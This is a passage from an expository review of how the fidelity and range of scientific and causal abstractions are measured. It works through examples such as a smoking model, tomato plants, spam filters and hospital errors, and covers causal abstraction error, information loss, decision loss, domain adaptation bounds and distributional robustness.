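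The second calculation used the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Machta and colleagues used a 64 × 64 grid and 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and 12 for the influences between nearby sites. They set the model at its critical temperature, where patches of aligned magnets occur at every size, so the details don't simply average out. They then repeatedly discarded half of the sites and recalculated the matrix for the rest. The eigenvalues for the outside field and for the distance from the critical temperature hardly shrank, while the other eleven kept shrinking. The same two-parameter description also fits a liquid turning into a gas near its critical point, although a liquid contains nothing like a grid of magnets.

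Models with a few "stiff" combinations of parameters and many unimportant ones are called sloppy. They also occur outside physics, for instance in a model of signalling inside cells whose eigenvalues span more than ten orders of magnitude. Most of the precision a biologist might use in specifying such a model's parameters would make no difference to its predictions.

This insensitivity depends on what someone observes. The hopping model was not sloppy when the team looked at every step, nor was the magnet when they looked at every site, and an experiment designed to measure one parameter at a time would show no hierarchy. The diffusion equation's range therefore excludes very short times. Renormalisation is also hard to carry out for most systems, and according to *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014), it is usually limited to those with special symmetries, such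 as looking the same at every scale. Cells have no clear gap between the small scale and the large one, so biologists can observe that a model is sloppy without being able to derive a simpler model from it.

In some systems, small details grow in importance. If a second pendulum hangs from the bob of the first and both swing widely, a difference of a thousandth of a degree in the starting angle soon changes where both bobs are. Weather is similarly sensitive, so forecasters can't predict whether it will rain on the 14th of next July, though they can predict the month's average temperature. Cryptographers design ciphers so that changing any one of the 128 bits in a typical key changes about half the bits of the output. Decrypting a message with a key that has 127 correct bits therefore produces gibberish.

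Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tested whether a trained network becomes insensitive to its own details. They trained a small layer on top of a fixed random network of 500 units to predict the next point in the path of a chaotic system, and repeated this with 100 different settings of the random network. Then they measured how much information about those settings could be learned from how well the trained layer tracked the system's true state, compared with how much could be learned from the activity of the 500 units. On their scale, 0 means the layer's tracking gives as much information about the settings as the units' activity does, and 1 means it gives none.

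The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, and half of the rise came within about eight rounds. It rose by a similar amount on chaotic systems the network hadn't been trained on. But it also reached about 0.85 when Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets, so part of the rise didn't come from learning the task. The score also depends only on how well each layer tracks the true state, and two layers could do that equally well in different ways. The experiment is evidence that parameter details can disappear from what a network learns, but it doesn't test how often this happens in physical systems.

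### Stable causal mechanisms

Some models carry over to new situations because they predict an effect from its cause. Suppose a gardener wants to predict the heights of tomato plants. Each extra litre of water a week adds 10 cm, and differences in seed and sunlight add or subtract another 10 cm or so. The gardener also ties each plant to a cane cut to roughly its height, so the length of the cane predicts the plant's height very well, even though it doesn't affect it. In another garden, where the canes are cut carelessly, cane length no longer predicts height well, but each extra litre of water still adds 10 cm.

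The table gives each rule's typical error when the amount of water varies by about a litre between plants. The canes match the plants to within about 5 cm in the first garden and 20 cm in the second.

| Rule, fitted in the first garden | Error in first garden | Error in second garden |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from water | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| Predict from cane length | 4.7 cm | 17.8 cm |
| Always guess the average | 14.1 cm | 14.1 cm |

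Canes give the better predictions in the first garden, but in the second, the rule based on canes is worse than ignoring them. The rule would also fail in the first garden if someone acted on it, because a longer cane doesn't make a plant taller. It therefore lacks the invariance under intervention that Hitchcock and Woodward look for in an explanation.

In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned the idea into a test they called invariant causal prediction. It needs data from several environments, such as different gardens. For every set of predictors, the statistician fits a single rule to all the data, checks whether the rule's errors look the same in each environment, and discards the set if they don't. The set of true causes should always pass, so any predictor in every surviving set must be one of the causes.

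With only the two gardens above, canes fail the test, whether alone or combined with water. Water alone passes, but so does using no predictor, because watering is similar in both gardens and the heights vary by the same amount in each. The test therefore can't identify water as a cause. Adding a third garden where the watering varies twice as much solves this, because the heights there vary more and only water still gives the same errors in every garden. The environments must differ enough for the wrong predictors to fail the test, without changing how the plants respond to water.

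That last condition often fails. In heavy clay, an extra litre of water may rot the roots. Water affects height in both soils, but its effect depends on drainage, so a rule learned in sand has a narrow range even though it is causal. A causal rule carries over only to situations where the mechanism behind it is the same. If the statistician includes a garden with clay soil, every set of predictors may fail, which is a sign that the mechanism has changed.

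Levins described in 1966 how one model could cover many different causes. He proposed that a community of species has "sufficient parameters", a small number of high-level quantities through which thousands of low-level ones have their effects. For example, all the interactions among an animal's genes enter population genetics models only as "fitness". Another of his examples is environmental uncertainty, which can come from changing weather, patchy habitat or scarce food. In his models, uncertainty leads species to use a wider variety of habitats and resources. A biologist can apply that result in a desert or on an island without first finding out what causes the uncertainty.

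The same feature limits what the model can be used for. Levins pointed out that nobody can work backwards from uncertainty to its source, so a conservationist who wants to reduce it needs another model to decide whether to act on the food supply or the habitat. There may also be more than one reasonable way to define a high-level quantity. Levins gave two formulas for how widely a species spreads itself and applied both to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* scored higher than a species labelled X6 on one formula (14.4 to 13.9) and lower on the other (10.5 to 12.0). He thought that neither formula was the true one and that biologists should choose whichever proved more useful.

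Causal models are especially likely to fail when they predict what people will do, because people can respond to the model itself. Suppose a side road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars an hour, and the main road always takes 40. With the usual 500 cars an hour, the side road takes 30 minutes. If a traffic app announces this and another 1,000 drivers an hour switch to the side road, it takes 50 minutes. The relation between cars and delay still held, but the forecast was wrong because it relied on a fixed number of cars, and announcing it changed that number. The economist Robert Lucas argued similarly in 1976 that economic relations estimated under one government policy can stop holding under another because people change their expectations.

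A forecast that changes people's behavior can sometimes still come true if the model includes their response. If the app announces 40 minutes, drivers have no reason to prefer either road, and the forecast comes true if 1,000 of them take the side road. This works because the drivers don't mind whether the forecast is right, whereas a burglar who reads the police's prediction of which street will be burgled next has a reason to choose a different one.

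## How is the fidelity of an abstraction measured?

One test of an abstraction's fidelity compares two ways of making the same prediction. The first is to run the detailed model and then summarise the result. The second is to summarise the starting point and then run the coarse model. The difference between the two results is the *abstraction error*, which should be small if the details that the abstraction discards make little difference to the prediction. For a pendulum, a physicist could calculate where every atom of the bob will be in one second and work out the cord's angle from that, or work out the angle now and use the equation of motion to predict the angle in one second. If both methods give the same angle, the abstraction has lost nothing that matters for predicting it.

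### Causal models and the exact test

Most work on abstraction error uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. Some values come from outside the model, and a full setting of these is called a *context*. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value.

*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) uses a toy model of smoking with made-up numbers. In the model, one person in five is under high stress. Stress makes people more likely to smoke, and both stress and smoking raise the risk of lung cancer.

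| | Risk for a non-smoker | Risk for a smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Low stress | 10% | 60% |
| High stress | 20% | 70% |

Suppose an intervention stops everyone from smoking. Four fifths of people then have a 10% risk and one fifth have a 20% risk, so the average is 12%. If an intervention made everyone smoke, the average would be 62%. A coarse model that leaves out stress and gives only these two averages passes the test exactly.

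Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, state the general condition. Write M_L for the detailed (low-level) model and M_H for the coarse (high-level) one. The coarse model is an exact abstraction if, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

Here M_L(u, i) is the state the detailed model reaches, and τ, τ_U and ω are the maps that summarise states, contexts and interventions. When the models give probabilities, the two routes must give the same probability distribution.

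Whether a coarse model is exact can depend on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in the detailed and coarse models. But making voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters. The coarse model can be exact only if such interventions are not allowed.

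Exactness also fails when a coarse model merges interventions that have different effects, as *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) explains. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives the example of total cholesterol. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but affect the heart differently, because one raises LDL cholesterol and the other raises HDL. A model that contains only the total makes the same prediction for both diets, so it must be wrong about at least one.

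### Worst-case and average error

Few useful abstractions are exact, so a measure has to express how far apart the two routes end up. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, take the largest gap:

d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of max over i and u of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ),

where d is a distance between states of the coarse model. The minimum gives the coarse model the benefit of the best available way of matching up contexts. If d_τ is no larger than the user's tolerance, the coarse model's range includes every allowed situation.

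Judging an abstraction by its worst-case error can be too strict. Beckers and colleagues point out that one way to bring a room to an average of 70 °F is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but nobody setting a thermostat intends this. They therefore also define an error that averages over contexts and over the ways someone might carry out the intervention, weighted by how likely each is. Another of their measures is the probability that the error exceeds some limit.

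These measures can differ greatly. Suppose a coarse model of an office contains only the average temperature and predicts that every desk will be at that temperature. The heater has a fan, so a certain desk is at the average 99 times in 100 and is 10 degrees off once. The worst-case error for that desk is 10 degrees, the average error is 0.1 degrees, and the probability of an error above 5 degrees is 1%. A person who works there would probably care about the average error, while someone who stores vaccines on the desk would care about the other two. (Errors can also be combined over many environments, as in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025).)

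The user must also choose the distance d. Beckers and colleagues leave it open because researchers who study the same data may care about different variables. A researcher interested in people's height but not their gender can give errors about gender zero weight. The same abstraction can therefore have different errors for different researchers.

### Comparing probabilities

Another approach avoids choosing a distance between outcomes by comparing the probabilities that the two routes give. The mathematician Eigil Rischel proposed the Jensen–Shannon distance for this in 2020. For probability distributions p and q with midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

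D(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/m(x) ).

The abstraction error is the largest value of D over all interventions and all sets of variables they might affect. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) adopts this measure and uses it to connect data from French and British laboratories that study how to coat battery electrodes.

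In the smoking example, Zennaro and colleagues compare the detailed model with a coarse one that gives a cancer risk of 20% without smoking and 70% with it. If an intervention stops everyone from smoking, the detailed route gives probabilities of 0.88 for no cancer and 0.12 for cancer, and the coarse route gives 0.8 and 0.2. The midpoint is 0.84 and 0.16, so

KL(p‖m) = 0.88 ln(0.88/0.84) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.16) ≈ 0.0064,

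KL(q‖m) = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.84) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.16) ≈ 0.0056.

Their average is 0.0060, and its square root is 0.077. If everyone smokes, the two routes give 0.38/0.62 and 0.3/0.7, and the same calculation gives 0.060. The abstraction error is the larger of the two results, 0.077.

The coarse model overstates the risk by 8 percentage points in both cases, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is larger for non-smokers. That distance measures how easily one could tell the two distributions apart from data, and it takes fewer patients to distinguish a risk of 12% from one of 20% than 62% from 70%. A measure in the style of Beckers and colleagues, which counts a wrong prediction about one person as a distance of 1, gives 0.08 in both cases.

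The error also depends on the base of the logarithm. With base 2, which makes the largest possible distance 1, the error of 0.077 becomes 0.093. Errors from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Errors that add up

Modellers often simplify a model in stages and check each version only against the one before. This is safe only if the errors of the stages limit the total error. Rischel and Weichwald show that the stage errors don't limit the total when they are measured by KL divergence, the common measure used in the formula above.

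In an example from Rischel and Weichwald, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. Removing the influence of one from the model gives an error of 0.22 for the intervention that turns both to their highest setting. Removing the influence of the other in a second step gives an error of 0.39. The error between the original model and the final one is 1.52, more than twice the sum of the two. For that setting, the original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest point on the scale, and the final model gives about 1%. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01%, but their formulas give 1.2%.) They also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large, however small the errors of the two steps are.

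The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't have this problem, because going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Rischel and Weichwald build their error measure on it:

error(f) = max over S of D( I′_S, f^m ∘ I_S ∘ f^i ).

S is a set of coarse variables on which someone intervenes, and I′_S is the coarse model's prediction. On the other route, f^i randomly selects a detailed intervention that could carry out the coarse one. I_S is the detailed model's prediction for that intervention, and f^m summarises the result. For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22 on this measure, and the total error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42.

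This also gives a way to estimate how far a coarse model is from reality. If experiments show that the detailed model is within a certain distance of the real system, the coarse model is within that distance plus the abstraction error. This sum is only an upper limit, because a coarse model can be closer to reality than the detailed model it came from if the detailed model has mistakes in the parts that the abstraction removes.

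Rischel and Weichwald object to choosing a distance between outcomes because the modeller has to decide how much each coarse variable matters before deciding which coarse variables to use. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids that choice, but it ignores the size of a miss. If a coarse model predicts 20 °C with certainty, the distance is at its maximum whether the detailed model predicts 21 °C or 40 °C with certainty. For quantities like temperature, where near misses are better than wide ones, a measure that accounts for the size of the miss is more informative. Rischel and Weichwald accept that such measures can also add up properly, as long as summarising never moves two states further apart.

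### Variables that the abstraction leaves out

The coarse model that gives 12% and 62% has no error as long as people intervene only on smoking. If a war puts everyone under high stress, the true risks become 20% and 70%, and the model's error rises from 0 to 0.077. An abstraction that drops a variable relies on that variable either making no difference or keeping its usual distribution, and the standard definitions don't include a test for this.

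In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty measures could tell correct explanations from broken ones. They built ten simulated systems, each with an agreed high-level explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Measures that compare only outputs, or only the information that the two models contain, were unreliable. Only causal measures were reliable, and only when they included interventions on the variables that the explanation leaves out.

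Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the causal abstraction error, samples interventions of both kinds and compares the two routes for each. Interchange intervention accuracy, a related score for neural networks, compares only the outputs. The causal abstraction error passed every test, and in some cases its value stabilised after only 30 sampled interventions. But the benchmark gives less guidance about which measure to use for ranking two imperfect explanations, because that is harder than recognising a broken one.

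### Models with no error and no content

Merging everything into a single state is the easiest way to get an abstraction error of zero, because both routes then lead to that state whatever the intervention. A model of smoking whose only state is "something happens" is perfectly consistent with the detailed model but useless to a doctor. A search for the abstraction with the smallest error could therefore select this model.

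Zennaro and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for lost information, so that the search minimises e + λi, where e is the abstraction error, i is the information loss and λ sets their relative importance. To calculate i, they try to reconstruct the detailed model's probabilities from the coarse model. When several detailed states share one coarse state, each gets an equal share of the coarse state's probability. They then take i to be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the reconstructed and original probabilities.

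| Coarse model | Abstraction error | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risks, 20% of people smoke | 0 | 0.24 |
| Correct risks, 80% of people smoke | 0 | 0.44 |
| One state | 0 | 0.37 |

All three models have zero error, but their information loss differs. However, ranking by information loss puts the one-state model above a model with the correct cancer risks, because the latter's share of smokers differs from the 24% in the detailed model.

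Whether this ranking is reasonable depends on the question. The number of smokers doesn't affect what would happen if everyone stopped smoking, so the model with 80% smokers predicts that perfectly. But the number matters a lot to a doctor who wants to guess from a patient's diagnosis whether the patient smokes. Among people without cancer, 12% smoke in the detailed model and 63% in the one with too many smokers.

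Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, improved on this by measuring information loss under interventions. They define four measures, which differ in where the two routes start and end. The usual abstraction error, which they call interventional consistency, compares the routes in the coarse model. *Interventional information loss* instead translates the coarse prediction back into detailed variables and compares it with the detailed prediction. In symbols,

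consistency: D( α_Y ∘ μ, ν ∘ α_X )

information loss: D( μ, α_Y⁺ ∘ ν ∘ α_X ),

where μ and ν are the detailed and coarse predictions, α_X and α_Y summarise causes and effects, and α_Y⁺ undoes the summary by dividing probability equally.

A one-state model always has zero consistency error, but not zero error on the other measures. Translated back, a one-state model of smoking gives everyone a 50% chance of cancer. The true chance for non-smokers is 12%, so the model's information loss is 0.30. The coarse model with risks of 20% and 70% is clearly better on this measure. It merges no outcomes of smoking or cancer, so its information loss is the same as its consistency error, 0.077.

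The 2023 paper also tests whether the choice of measure matters. In its example, a laboratory has a detailed model of lung cancer and wants a simple one that links smoking to an index of health. With the most consistent abstraction, the two routes agreed almost perfectly about the index, giving probabilities of 61% and 60% for non-smokers. With the abstraction that lost the least information, they gave 41% and 50%.

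The order changed when the laboratory used the simple model to replace part of the detailed one and then predicted car accidents.

| Method | Accident probability, non-smokers | Accident probability, smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model alone | 68% | 77% |
| With the abstraction chosen for consistency | 26% | 34% |
| With the abstraction chosen for information loss | 43% | 68% |

Consistency is the right measure for someone who will use only the coarse variables, while information loss is right for someone who has to return to the detailed ones. A weakness of the information loss measure is that it divides probability equally among detailed states, even though some may be far more common than others.

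### Measuring fidelity by decisions

An agent that uses a model to choose actions may care less about how accurate the model's predictions are than about how much worse its choices are for relying on them. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, provides a way to measure this. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it always acts as well as possible.

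A state abstraction merges states, and the agent plans as though the merged states were the same. A driver whose map merges two junctions has to turn the same way at both, even if left is better at one and right at the other. The decision loss is the reward the driver misses as a result.

If merged states have the same rewards and their actions lead to the same merged states, merging them loses nothing. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as another two-route test, in which planning one step ahead in the abstract model and then translating the values to the detailed model gives the same result as translating first and then planning. But in many environments no two states are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman note in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017). They prove that an agent can merge *nearly* identical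 states with a limited loss, for four definitions of "nearly".

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives a bound that separates the effect of the abstraction from the effect of imperfect planning:

largest error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem. The abstraction error is the largest difference between any state and the states that stand in for it, counting the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted difference in where the actions lead. This is not the gap between probabilities described above. The comparison pairs each action with its closest match in the other state, so a left turn at one junction can correspond to a right turn at another. The bound assumes finitely many states and actions, and a measure of difference large enough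 to cover every value estimate the agent might hold.

This limits the error in the agent's estimates but not the reward it loses. In 1994, Satinder Singh and Richard Yee showed that the agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in reward if every estimate is within ε of the true value and the agent chooses actions by looking one step ahead in the real environment and applying those estimates.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no state is worth more than 10. If the agent has solved the abstract problem exactly and the abstraction error is 0.01, its value estimates are within 0.1 of the true values and it loses at most 1.8. If the abstraction error is 0.1, the limit is 18, which is more than the 10 it could possibly lose. Such guarantees are useful only for very accurate abstractions or agents that don't look far ahead. Actual losses can be much smaller, and Rosas found near-optimal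 performance in several small test problems after discarding much of the information about states and actions.

### When better predictions lead to worse decisions

In the smoking example, prediction error and decision loss can rank two abstractions in opposite orders. Suppose a health service values preventing a case of cancer at £100,000, and a programme that gets one smoker to stop costs £48,000. According to the detailed model, stopping cuts the risk from 62% to 12%, which is worth £50,000, so the service should pay for the programme and gain £2,000 per smoker.

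Compare the published coarse model, with risks of 20% and 70%, to a rival that gives 14% and 60%.

| Coarse model | Abstraction error | Estimated benefit of stopping | Decision | Loss per smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 20% and 70% | 0.077 | £50,000 | Pay | £0 |
| Risks of 14% and 60% | 0.021 | £46,000 | Don't pay | £2,000 |

The rival model's abstraction error is less than a third of the published model's, but the rival wrongly leads the service to refuse. The published model overstates both risks by the same amount, so its errors cancel when the service subtracts one risk from the other. The one-state model implies that stopping makes no difference, so it also leads the service to refuse and costs £2,000 per smoker. Decision loss therefore penalises an uninformative model without a separate term for information.

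A different decision reverses the ranking. Suppose the service is considering whether to scan people who have stopped smoking. A scan costs £15,000 and prevents the whole £100,000 loss if the person has cancer. Their true risk is 12%, so a scan is worth £12,000 on average and the service shouldn't offer it. The rival model estimates the risk at 14%, so a service using it would correctly decide not to scan. The published model estimates it at 20%, so a service using that model would pay for the scans and lose an average of £3,000 per scan.

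Rischel and Weichwald argue that someone who knows what a model is for can judge it by the actions it would lead them to take, instead of by its abstraction error. A health service deciding only on the smoking programme should choose the published model. If it doesn't yet know which decisions it will face, the rival model is safer, because none of its risk estimates is off by more than 2 percentage points.

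## How is the range of an abstraction measured?

Measuring an abstraction's range requires finding its error in many situations and summarising the results. The choice of summary can decide which of two abstractions looks better. Suppose a hospital group tests two coarse models of a disease, A and B, in ten hospitals, measuring how far each model's predicted risks are from the true ones. A's error is 0.02 in nine hospitals and 0.30 in the tenth. B's error is 0.06 in all ten.

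| Summary | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.048 | 0.06 | A |
| Worst error | 0.30 | 0.06 | B |
| Hospitals within a tolerance of 0.05 | 9 | 0 | A |
| Hospitals within a tolerance of 0.10 | 9 | 10 | B |

The average also depends on how much weight each hospital gets. If half of the group's patients go to the tenth hospital, A's average error per patient is 0.16, and B is better by that measure too.

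Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, write Rₑ(f) for the error of model f in environment e (here, a hospital), and Q for a probability distribution over environments. The usual summaries are then

average: E[Rₑ(f)], with e drawn from Q

worst case: max over e of Rₑ(f).

They object that a model with a good average can still do badly in a large group of environments, while a model built for the worst case is too cautious, because the worst case is unlikely to happen. Their alternative is a quantile, the smallest error t that the model stays within in at least a share α of environments:

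min { t : Pr(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α }.

The quantile reverses the threshold count, in that the user fixes the share of environments, α, and gets back a tolerance. For α = 0.9, the tolerance is 0.02 for A and 0.06 for B. For α = 0.95, A's rises to 0.30. A user unsure whether to ask for 90% or 95% therefore can't use the quantile to choose between the two models.

We can't decide mathematically which summary to use. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model's user should choose. An engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals may not know where doctors will use it. A cautious doctor may want the best worst-case performance, while one who knows the hospital well may prefer the best average. Singh and colleagues therefore train models that let the doctor make this choice after training.

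### A limit on the error in a new environment

All of these summaries need the model's error in each environment. When nobody has checked the model in a new environment, it is sometimes possible to calculate a limit on its error there. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to a classifier h, a rule that sorts inputs into two groups, which has learned from a source environment S and has to work in a target environment T:

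ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the emails of existing users and has to work for a new user. Suppose the filter can only count links, and marks an email as spam if it has at least a certain number. The existing users' emails have 0 to 9 links, with each number equally common, and those with 4 or more are spam. The new user's emails have 1 to 10 links, again equally common. The new user reads a newsletter that always has 4 links, so only their emails with 5 or more are spam.

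| Term | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | The filter's error for existing users | 0 |
| ½ d(S, T) | How differently the two sets of emails are distributed, as far as such filters can tell | 0.1 |
| λ | The lowest total error, adding both environments, that any single filter of this kind can have | 0.1 |

The limit is therefore 20%. The filter's true error for the new user is 10%, because it wrongly blocks the newsletter.

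Two filters with different cut-offs may disagree about some emails, and they may disagree more often in one environment than in the other. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of filters. For example, filters with cut-offs of 10 and 11 disagree about a tenth of the new user's emails and none of the existing users', and no pair has a larger difference, so d is 0.2. A difference between the environments that no filter in the class responds to, such as the colour of the text, adds nothing to d. An older measure counts every difference between the two distributions. It would make the limit needlessly high, and nobody can estimate that measure accurately from a finite sample.

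The proof compares h with h\*, the filter that achieves λ. In the target environment, h's error is at most h\*'s error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher than in the source environment, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

We can estimate d by training a second classifier to tell which environment an email came from. This doesn't require knowing which of the new emails are spam. The best such classifier here assigns an email to the new user if it contains links and to the existing users otherwise. It is wrong 45% of the time on an equal mix, so ½ d = 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. Working from samples adds a term to the limit, because the samples may be unrepresentative by chance. For a filter as simple as this one, with 10,000 emails from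 each environment and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 0.19, which nearly doubles the limit. With a million emails from each, it falls to about 0.02. More flexible classifiers need more data.

The last term, λ, is the weak point because finding it requires correct labels from the new environment. Suppose another new user gets emails with the same numbers of links as the existing users, but wants the promotions and regards everything else as junk. The divergence is zero and the filter is perfect for existing users, but it is wrong about every email the new user receives. The formula accounts for this because λ is 1, but unlabelled emails would not reveal this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the bound is "not a magic transfer theorem" for this reason. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) addresses this problem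 by comparing the joint distributions of inputs and labels, instead of the distributions of inputs alone.

A small λ isn't enough either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes proofs that if the inputs in the new environment are too different, a learner can be wrong there more than half the time, even when λ is small and the correct labels follow the same rule in both environments. For instance, the existing users never receive an email with 10 links, so their data doesn't show whether such an email is spam, just as three settings of the lamp's switches don't determine the fourth.

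If the bound is below the tolerance, the new environment is within the model's range. The environment may still be within range if the bound is above the tolerance, as it would be here for a tolerance of 15%.

### A neighbourhood of environments

Ben-David and colleagues' bound concerns one new environment at a time, while *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* tries to control an abstraction's error across a neighbourhood of environments. An environment here is a probability distribution over the influences from outside a causal model, such as how common high stress is in the smoking example. An exact abstraction passes the two-route test in one environment, and a "uniform" abstraction passes it in all of them. Learning a uniform abstraction from data would take samples from infinitely many environments. A robust abstraction only has to work in every environment within some distance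 of the one the data came from.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the data points, at a minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. If every desk in an office gets 2 degrees warmer, the distribution of desk temperatures has moved a distance of 2. The method looks for the summarising map τ with the smallest error in the worst environment within a radius r:

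min over τ of max over ρ within r of E[error(τ, ρ, i)],

where ρ is the environment and the average is over interventions i. A radius of zero gives an ordinary abstraction, and as the radius grows, the result approaches a uniform one.

For linear maps, the paper proves a limit on the worst-case error. For a single intervention it is

(z + r_H + r_L‖τ‖)²,

where z is the misfit in the original data, r_H and r_L are the largest shifts allowed in the coarse and detailed data, and ‖τ‖ is the largest factor by which the map stretches a shift. Suppose two maps fit equally well, with z = 3, and the allowed shifts are r_H = 1 and r_L = 2. If one map halves shifts, its worst-case error is at most (3 + 1 + 1)² = 25. If the other doubles them, its limit is (3 + 1 + 4)² = 64. Two abstractions with the same measured fidelity can thus have very different guarantees nearby.

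The user still has to pick the radius. The paper gives a formula for a radius that contains the true environment with high probability, but without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, this radius shrinks slowly as data accumulate. With six variables, halving it takes about 64 times as much data.

In experiments on simulated linear systems, the ordinary method, which ignores shifts, was slightly more accurate than the robust one on clean test data, but became less accurate than it as the researchers added noise. The robust method's largest gain was on coloured images of handwritten digits. With the noise at its maximum, the ordinary method's error was about 22,200, compared with 215 for the robust method at the recommended radius and 48 at the best-performing one. On real data from battery manufacturing, the gain was modest: the error fell from 320 to 297 at the recommended radius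 and 268 at the best-performing one, while results varied by around 150. In a lung cancer simulation where the researchers had deliberately mismatched some interventions, the recommended radius gave an error of 459, much worse than the ordinary method's 306, while the best-performing radius gave 304. A user who has no data from the shifted environments can't know which radius will perform best.

### From a tolerance to a distance

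Choosing a radius is hard because few people have a sense of what a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 means. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, reverse the procedure. The user sets the largest acceptable average error, y, and the calculation finds the smallest shift that would exceed it. They call this a model's stability:

I(y) = min over Q of { KL(Q‖P) : average error under Q ≥ y },

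where P is the distribution of cases in the data and Q is a shifted version of it. This is close to range as a distance, since it gives how far conditions can move before the model leaves its tolerance. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive than those that require the size of the shift in advance.

For example, suppose the ten hospitals have equal shares of the patients and the tolerance is 0.10. Model A's average error reaches 0.10 when the tenth hospital's share rises to about 29%, which is a KL divergence of 0.13. An administrator may be able to judge whether that could happen. Model B's average error never reaches 0.10, no matter how patients move between the hospitals, so its stability is infinite.

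B can have infinite stability and still fail in a new setting, because the calculation considers only new mixtures of what is already in the data. The KL divergence is infinite whenever Q contains something that never occurs under P, so an eleventh hospital where B's error is 0.50 would not lower B's stability. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) partly removes this limitation by using a distance related to Wasserstein's, which lets data points take new values as well as become more or less common.

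Namkoong and colleagues give an example of why the average alone isn't enough. They trained two standard classifiers on data from 2015 to predict whether people were using healthcare. The two were almost equally accurate on other data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged greatly on data from the following years.

Stability takes a lot of data to estimate when the user's tolerance is high, because the answer then depends on rare, large errors. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimation method avoids this. If errors follow an exponential distribution, halving the uncertainty takes about four times as much data when the tolerance is twice the average error, and about a thousand times as much when it is ten times the average.

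### Testing in conditions the model hasn't seen

A more direct method is to fit a model in some conditions and test it in others. The comparison of the two gardens was such a test, and only the rule based on canes failed it.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, used this method to test the internal states of neural networks. They illustrate it with berries that are red or blue and round or long. If a network represents each berry by two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, someone who has seen only round berries can learn to read the colour from the first number, and the same rule works for long berries. If the network instead has four units, one for each combination of colour and shape, that person learns what the two "round" units mean but nothing about the other two, and so can only guess the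 colour of a long berry.

The four-unit network contains all the information, and a reader trained on every kind of berry would make no mistakes. An ordinary test, with berries of both shapes in training and testing, therefore gives the two networks the same score. Their scores differ only when the reader is trained on berries of one shape and tested on berries of the other.

Each stimulus in the experiment depended on five *latent variables*, quantities that the network doesn't receive directly. Johnston and Fusi first scrambled these into a representation with close to 200 dimensions, in which only about 4% of units were active at a time. They then trained a second network on this scrambled input to perform several tasks at once. Each task was to classify stimuli by which side of a randomly chosen boundary their five variables lay on. They fitted a linear decoder to the trained network's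 internal states using stimuli from one half of the latent-variable space, and tested it on stimuli from the other half.

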